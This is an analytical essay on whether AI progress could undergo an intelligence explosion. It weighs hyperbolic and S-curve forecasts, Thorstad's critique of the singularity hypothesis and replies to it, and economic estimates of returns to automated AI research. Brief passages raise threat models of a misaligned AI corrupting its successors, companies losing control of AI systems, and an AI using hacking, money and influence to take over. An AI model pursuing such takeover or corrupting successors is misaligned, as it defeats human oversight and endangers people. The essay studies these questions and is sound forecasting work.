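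Von Foerster's curve is a hyperbola. An exponential takes the same time for each doubling and never reaches infinity. On this curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit before a fixed date, and the curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen.

For 1975, the time remaining is 51.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 it becomes 49.9, and 179 billion divided by 49.9 is 3.6 billion. Other years work the same way:

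| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had departed from the formula long before. The formula, a hyperbola, requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, to 1.9 percent a year in 1975 and 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and then declined, mainly because birth rates fell, as Faktoje (2024) explains. The total population stayed close to the curve for another twenty years or so because it had started above it, so the forecast would have looked accurate to anyone who checked only the total.

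The world had about 8.3 billion people when the predicted Friday came. The date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a similar curve with its doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast half a century before von Foerster. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he used the doubling rate of coal production as a model for technology in general, and then for human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World coal output has since risen roughly eightfold, only three doublings in more than a century. Adams had no reason to expect the AI boom from coal production, though it did arrive close to his date.

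### Why early data can't show where a curve will bend

These failures help Modis's case that runaway curves don't last. But the logistic equation makes it just as hard to predict when they will end. Early in the process, the equation reduces to:

*X* ≈ *Ce*^(*αt*), where *C* = *Me*^(−*αt*₀)

Here *t*₀ is the midpoint, when *X* reaches half its ceiling, *M*. We can estimate *C* and *α* from early data, but many pairs of *M* and *t*₀ produce the same *C*. A high ceiling with a late midpoint can therefore give the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint.

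Suppose that some measure of AI ability stands at 1 today and would double every year if nothing limited it. If the ceiling is 100, growth is now 1 percent slower than it would be without a ceiling, and the measure will reach half the ceiling in 6.6 years. If the ceiling is 10,000, growth is 0.01 percent slower, and reaching half the ceiling will take 13.3 years. To tell the two curves apart today, someone would have to know the growth rate without a ceiling and measure the actual rate to within 1 percent.

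Modis's own forecasts of world population differ greatly depending on the period he used. He got a ceiling of 9 billion when he fitted an S-curve to the twentieth century, but 1.75 trillion, to be reached around the year 2700, when he fitted one to the period since the time of Christ. He gave the larger figure a margin of error of 75 percent, but even the low end of that range is far above 9 billion.

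Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bases his reply to skeptics on this difficulty. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander 2026), he accepts that all exponentials eventually become S-curves (also called sigmoids), but he objects that forecasters keep expecting trends to level off around the time they make their forecasts. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's measurements of AI ability, and the next model released beat the trend they had judged most likely.

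Alexander also gives an example that supports Modis. Propeller planes gave way to successive kinds of jet, and each raised the airspeed record until it reached about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed. This succession of S-curves stopped, as Modis says successions do. Alexander argues that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted the limit from what engines can do and what governments would pay for, but not from the shape of the curve.

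Alexander recommends applying Lindy's law to a process that nobody understands, which means expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for *T* years has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, *T* is 7, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. Alexander thinks anyone who expects AI to level off before it becomes dangerous should either accept this default or give a model that justifies a different answer.

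That is a reasonable demand to make of a confident skeptic, but the rule supports the proponents' case less than it seems to. It also gives a 50 percent chance that the trend will end by 2033, and it doesn't predict how capable AI will be by then. The forecast also depends on the starting date, and counting from the first AI programs of the 1950s would make it much longer. A commenter on *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* argues more cautiously that people who don't know when growth will end should prepare equally for an early end and a catastrophic one.

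A ceiling on growth does not rule out a fast takeoff. Modis remarks that even explosions follow a logistic curve, though a sharply rising one. To argue against fast takeoff, a skeptic therefore needs evidence that the ceiling is low or the climb is slow.

### A dispute about history or about facts?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's future are more about the history of technological change than about the technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think that AI will inevitably transform society, and weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it probable. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that long-range forecasts are worth making. Fisher and Severini class Modis as a weak skeptic because he makes such forecasts, as Kurzweil does, but with a different curve. On this view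 Modis has more in common with Kurzweil than with Boden, since he and Kurzweil both believe that one simple curve can describe everything from the Big Bang to the internet.

According to Fisher and Severini, every position depends on answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovations will keep outpacing bottlenecks. That seems right about the distant future, since no measurement available today could distinguish a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations per second from one of 10⁵⁰.

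But many of the disagreements are about the next ten years, and data have settled several of them. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and concluded that it had reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini report that the figure is now about 92 percent. In 2012 he found that an S-curve fitted American economic output three times better than an exponential, and predicted that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Over the following decade the economy grew by a little over 2 percent a year, which was no slower than in the decade before.

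AI skeptics have made the same mistake more recently. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, saw diminishing returns in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100 percent on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models improved. The length of the tasks that METR measures has no such maximum, and it kept growing quickly throughout 2026.

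Kurzweil and Modis argued mainly about speed, and neither expects extinction. Kurzweil thinks people will merge with their machines. Modis thinks society keeps dangerous trends under control, often without anyone intending it. He points out that car accidents killed about 24 Americans per 100,000 each year for about sixty years from the mid-1920s, even though the number of cars increased enormously. He also correctly predicted, from data up to 1988, that AIDS deaths would level off at just over 2 percent of all American deaths in the 1990s. But in both cases people had years to learn from the deaths, and a sudden AI takeover might not allow that.

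## David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the people who expect explosive growth haven't given good enough reasons for it. Unlike Modis, who predicted where growth would stop and was wrong several times, Thorstad makes no such prediction.

Thorstad explained why he chose to target the singularity hypothesis on an episode of the Into AI Safety podcast recorded in October 2025, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Around 2021 he wanted to answer the most extreme worries about AI, but people kept sending him forum and blog posts. The singularity hypothesis at least had detailed published defences by two philosophers he respected, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

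Thorstad has softened his claim about the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called them "scientifically implausible", but in the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. He still writes there that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", even though a claim can lack support without being false.

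### What the hypothesis requires

Thorstad's definition has three parts. A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and expects the acceleration to last until it causes a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he discusses is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves. The discontinuity comes when systems several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people control humanity's future. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

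Exponential growth is usually too slow to produce the rapid rise in intelligence that the singularity hypothesis predicts. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even with doubling every two years. Most proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, the kind von Foerster projected for world population. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

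Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. On the podcast he credits Chalmers with showing that doubts about the word "intelligence" don't remove the worry, because an explosion in some mixture of test scores and reasoning abilities would be just as alarming. Given these concessions, an AI that matched the best human in every field would not refute his argument, which concerns only what happens afterwards.

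### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He considers sustained explosive growth improbable even before looking at the details, so its proponents must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

The improbability of a thousandfold increase in a few years depends on what is growing. Such an increase would be unheard of for an economy but is ordinary in computing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of hardware adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 for the same money, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these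 increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, without self-improvement.

Proponents also do not need to believe that growth will actually become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working in the field believes this. A hyperbola may describe AI progress well across an enormous range of ability and then stop fitting. But the claim that intelligence itself, and not merely computing, will grow by orders of magnitude within months is still extraordinary, and proponents still need to provide strong evidence for it.

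### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the remaining ones are warier and live deeper. He gives figures from several fields. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

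Thorstad's most relevant example is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept spending more on research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

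Most proponents agree that ideas get harder to find. They reply that the number of researchers could grow even faster than the difficulty. Ord sets out the standard equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL^λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant for the productivity of that labour. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The value of *β* is larger the harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any *β* above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall over time.

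Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = *δC^λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Economists define the returns to research effort as *λ*/*β*. If this ratio is above 1, the exponent on *A* is also above 1 and growth accelerates, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that good estimates of the ratio for frontier AI are difficult to obtain.

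The chip figures help the proponents' case. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three millionfold, and keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have grown far more than the eighteenfold that Moore's law required. Diminishing returns of this size would therefore prevent an intelligence explosion only if extra computing power didn't translate into extra research, or if research needed something else that was in short supply. Thorstad argues for each of these conditions separately.

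AI's recent results in mathematics also complicate the fishing comparison. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Human experts had worked in these areas for years. AI may find plenty that human researchers missed, so it might make a run of easy discoveries in AI research before the decline Thorstad expects.

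### Bottlenecks and physical limits

If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The general formula is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time taken by the steps that can speed up, and *s* is how much faster those steps become. As *s* grows without limit, the result approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 when *p* is a half and 100 when it is 99 percent. Thorstad takes the argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. He expects some steps in AI development to resist, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Algorithms that people have refined for decades may also have little room left for improvement.

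But a tenfold speedup would be large. At the present rate of threefold a year, algorithms would take about 6.3 years to become a thousand times more efficient. At ten times that pace, they would take seven and a half months, as long as ideas didn't become much harder to find. At twice the pace, they would take about three years. A skeptic about fast takeoff therefore has to show that the slow steps make up a large share of AI research, not just that some exist.

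Ord's mathematics gives more support to Thorstad's case against a strict singularity. "Generation time" is Ord's term for the time needed to build one AI with the help of the previous one. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as a month, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and ability cannot become infinite however large each improvement is. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once the generation time stops shrinking. Yet growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and the lack of a strict singularity would then matter little to people living through it. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two.

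Thorstad next points to physical limits. Chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near them. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of smarter-than-human AI.

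The limit on money looks much closer. According to Into AI Safety, large technology companies were expected to spend almost $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would approach $30 trillion by 2030, about a quarter of current annual world output. Spending growth must therefore slow soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still reduce the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that skeptics often concentrate on hardware, while a feedback loop in software could run on existing chips.

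### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

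If he is right, this weakens the proponents' case more than the fishing argument does. In their equation, the proponents assumed that doubling efficiency doubles research. If doubling efficiency adds only one more small step in ability, the feedback is much weaker.

Whether growth is linear, however, depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers made the general point in 2010 that if an explosion occurs on one measure of intelligence, someone can always choose another, such as its logarithm, on which it doesn't. The useful measure for this debate is how much AI research a system can do, and neither Elo points nor transistor counts show that.

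Thorstad asked his opponents for a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had produced one. METR's task lengths now meet that request, and the tasks are similar to the work of AI research. A 27-hour task doesn't take 27 times the intelligence of a one-hour task, but a system that can do it unaided is far more useful to a laboratory. Of Thorstad's five reasons, this one has weakened the most since he wrote.

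Developers can also turn computing power into research by running more copies of a system, without making any single copy smarter. When Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, posted a reply to Thorstad on an online forum, a reader objected that copies of one AI are not like new colleagues, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must eventually settle for weaker ones. The reader agreed about a few copies, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Developers could reduce the problem by mixing different models, though most models learn from much the same text. In the equation above, shared blind spots would lower *λ*, because extra researchers who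 think alike add less.

### Turing and the proportionality thesis

After giving his own reasons for doubt, Thorstad considers arguments that might overcome them. Chalmers bases his argument on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original AI. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, an endless series of successors adds only about 21 percent in total.

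Chalmers thought that a 10 percent increase would, if anything, produce an increase of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He offered Alan Turing as evidence. He suggested that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad makes two good objections to the example of Turing. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Thorstad adds that the difference in design skill may not have been small, and that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything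 themselves.

This leaves the proportionality thesis with very little evidence. But Chalmers claimed less for it than Thorstad's treatment suggests. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, and needed the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations. He also wrote, in a sentence Thorstad doesn't quote, that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. He allowed "decades" for the step from human-level to smarter-than-human AI, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thought years would be a reasonable guess. His official argument therefore isn't about fast takeoff, if that means takeoff in months or less.

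### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom offers a more detailed argument:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An explosion follows if optimization power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

Thorstad examines each of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that the first computer copy of a human brain might be easy to improve, that an AI might read the whole Library of Congress, and that someone might supply more hardware. Thorstad finds all three plausible but sees no reason to think that any would produce superintelligence. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that a single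 clever insight might be enough, or that an AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it can rapidly improve itself. Thorstad replies, fairly, that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence.

Bostrom's historical argument is the most interesting. He supposes a system's capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence, *I*. Once the AI supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, the rate of change is *I* divided by 1/*I*, or *I*², which produces hyperbolic growth.

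Thorstad answers that effort wasn't constant, because semiconductor research rose eighteenfold, and that doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. The correction for effort matters less than he implies. While research effort rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors added with each doubling rose about three millionfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. With those figures, Bostrom's formula gives a growth rate of roughly *I*^1.8 instead of *I*², and intelligence still reaches infinity in finite time. Recalcitrance rose only in the sense that each doubling became harder, which is not how Bostrom defined it. Thorstad's objection therefore depends almost entirely on the difference between doubling hardware and doubling intelligence. He is right that Bostrom gave no evidence for treating the two as the same.

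### The weak singularity hypothesis

The fullest reply to Thorstad is *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model came up earlier. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis, which needs strong assumptions about growth, from a weak one. It defends both, but argues that the weak version has much better arguments behind it, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same dispute, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes important for safety.

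Thorstad does not accept the weak hypothesis as a substitute for the singularity hypothesis. On the podcast, he described the weak hypothesis as a prediction that AI will grow, not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and will reach human-level generality without going orders of magnitude beyond it. He called this "an entirely different claim" and accused people who now make it of backpedalling. He said that until very recently everybody agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth towards a discontinuity.

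That history is too simple. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that people used the word "singularity" in several ways, and he chose a moderate sense that didn't require growth towards infinity. Still, Thorstad is right that a weaker claim needs its own defence, and that nobody should use the strong version's frightening conclusions to support it.

Some of those conclusions still hold without extreme growth. Ord lists several dangers of recursive self-improvement that don't require infinite growth, or even growth by orders of magnitude. AI abilities could advance faster than safety research and government responses. Larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI could also corrupt the successors it helps build. If a fault takes two years to understand and AI goes from harmless to dangerous in one, it would hardly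 help for progress to level off the year after.

Physical limits don't help much against the weak hypothesis, because they restrict only how far AI can eventually go. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas also mostly affects the later stages. Bottlenecks restrict speed from the start, which makes them Thorstad's best argument against a takeoff in months. They have also become more important as AI has improved. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. When writing code takes so little time, the pace of AI research depends more on steps that haven't sped up, such as large training runs.

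### Extinction without a singularity

Thorstad thinks that doubts about the singularity weaken the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on rapid growth to explain how one AI could dominate the world. Some newer arguments don't assume rapid growth. He commends them for that but says they have more to prove. If AI develops slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. If AI is less than godlike, proponents must show that ordinary powers such as hacking, money and influence would be enough to destroy humanity. And if the danger is distant, later generations may be richer and better informed, and safety work done on today's systems may be useless for theirs.

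The point about distance is much weaker now than in 2022, when Thorstad published a first version and many researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. The point about rivals holds against a scenario in which a single AI takes over alone, but it doesn't cover Christiano's fear that several companies will lose control of similar systems at once. Thorstad's doubt about means is harder to answer. He cites Ord's earlier work for the view that even someone who set off every nuclear weapon to kill everyone would probably fail. Faster progress in AI research would bring an attempt sooner, but that isn't evidence that the attempt would succeed.

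## Can AI software progress feed on itself? The economic models and their estimates

Thorstad and his critics agree that ideas get harder to find, but disagree about whether AI research could gain workers faster than it used up its easy discoveries. Economists have modeled this question with an equation and, mostly since 2024, have tried to estimate its terms. Some of their estimates imply that progress would speed up, and others imply that it would slow down.

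### The threshold

The standard model is Charles Jones's equation, in which a higher *λ* means that extra researchers add more, and a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*, the efficiency of their software, *A*, grows at this rate:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *δC^λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Every doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*). With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4 that factor is about 1.15, and each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 15 percent more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the model gives:

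| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 26 months | 45 months | 91 months |
| The doubling after that | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| In the long run | infinite after 35 months | steady exponential growth | ever slower growth |

A thousandfold gain takes more than two years even in the accelerating case, so progress can feed on itself without producing a takeoff in months. But the first three doublings take almost half of that time, and people watching them might not notice much acceleration.

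The letter *r* has two meanings in these papers. Most economists use it for the returns to research effort, *λ*/*β*, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Both equal 1 exactly when *λ* equals *β*, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but the same value of *r* can imply very different speeds depending on the definition. The published estimates measure the ratio.

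### Estimates from past progress

AI does not yet do all the research, so economists estimate *r* from the work of human researchers. If efficiency grows at a constant rate while the research workforce also grows, the two effects in the equation must cancel, so *λ* times the growth rate of the workforce equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio *λ*/*β*, which is *r*, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the workforce. If efficiency doubles more often than the workforce does, *r* is above 1.

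Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this reasoning to three fields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli lists some of these alongside earlier results by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and adds a new one.

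| Field and source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cost of running AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That is the most relevant field, but its estimate has a serious weakness because computing power grew enormously over the same years, and some inventions help only when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Attributing the whole gain to researchers therefore makes the estimate too high for a world where the stock of chips has stopped growing.

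Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, so their estimate depends on where they drew each field's boundaries. Most estimates also cover only the main phase of training and leave out later training and tools, which may have improved faster. And they measure how much computing power developers need to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how much is needed to run one.

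Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's averages, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as now.

That result is less robust than the estimate of *r* behind it. A *λ* of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve, although the standard model assumes that *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the ratio of *λ* to *β* stays the same, lowering *λ* to 1 lengthens the 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.6 lengthens them to 37. The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, and historical data give a much better estimate of the ratio than of the difference.

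### Do researchers need more chips?

The equation also assumes that labour is the only input to research. Researchers test their ideas by training experimental models, which takes chips, and in a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips is fixed. The effect of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If *σ* is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully, and the threshold does not change. If *σ* is below 1, the chips cap research no matter how many researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case human researchers would have set off an explosion without AI.

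In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that decade while researchers' pay rose. If a laboratory responds to such a change by buying far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are substitutes. They estimated *σ* at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, high enough that computing would not be a bottleneck.

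Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of AI models. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest model, in which case ten times as much computing power allows no more experiments if models have also grown tenfold. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

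The data are too poor to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed, so the data can't show what happens when it does.

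The disagreement is over how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If models a thousandth of the size are enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. But a fixed advantage would only raise the limit on progress, and Whitfill and Wu note that it wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. To get past that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones.

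Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and think that more research could improve the method. They also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models. Even a firm limit wouldn't rule out a burst of progress, since research could speed up a great deal before reaching it.

### The time each generation takes

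In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. At that point, efficiency is doubling every two weeks, although a large training run currently takes three months or more. About two months later, the equation reaches infinity. This is possible because the equation assumes that every improvement can be used immediately to find the next.

Ord replaces this smooth growth with separate steps. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds of improvement. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

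- the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite;
- the improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

His example of the first condition comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings finish within four years. Even a small fixed improvement per round would reach infinity on that schedule. But if the rounds shrink only to a half, a third, a quarter of the first and so on, their total time grows without limit, and no fixed improvement per round, however large, can produce a vertical asymptote.

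Generation times almost certainly can't shrink towards zero, but a fast takeoff doesn't require that. Ord sketches a more likely course, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the research, becomes a steady but much faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and eventually levels off. If that faster pace were ten times the human one, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

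Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around long training runs. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level of ability sooner. They admit that nobody knows how far either could go. At the pace their calculation reaches after 17 months, a three-month training run would span six to seven doublings. To sustain that pace, developers would have to shorten the runs drastically or make most of their gains without them.

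Ord also warns against reading too much into a short run of data. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 is faster than exponential, but the total would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. He suggests that governments require laboratories to report their generation times, which would show more clearly how far the process could speed up.

### Efficiency and capability

The standard model treats the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli's model splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a given number of chips produces on those tasks.

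AI software progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates returns on the efficiency side by comparing two growth rates. Each year, the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has improved about 2.5-fold, and the staff of the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The resulting value of 1.07 is barely above the threshold. The estimate for the capability side is much higher, at 3.45, but it rests on a bolder assumption, that research work divides between short and long tasks in the same way as the 96 tasks METR uses to test models. From this, Tadepalli concludes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of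 the remaining work. But METR chose those tasks as a test, and they may not reflect how researchers spend their time.

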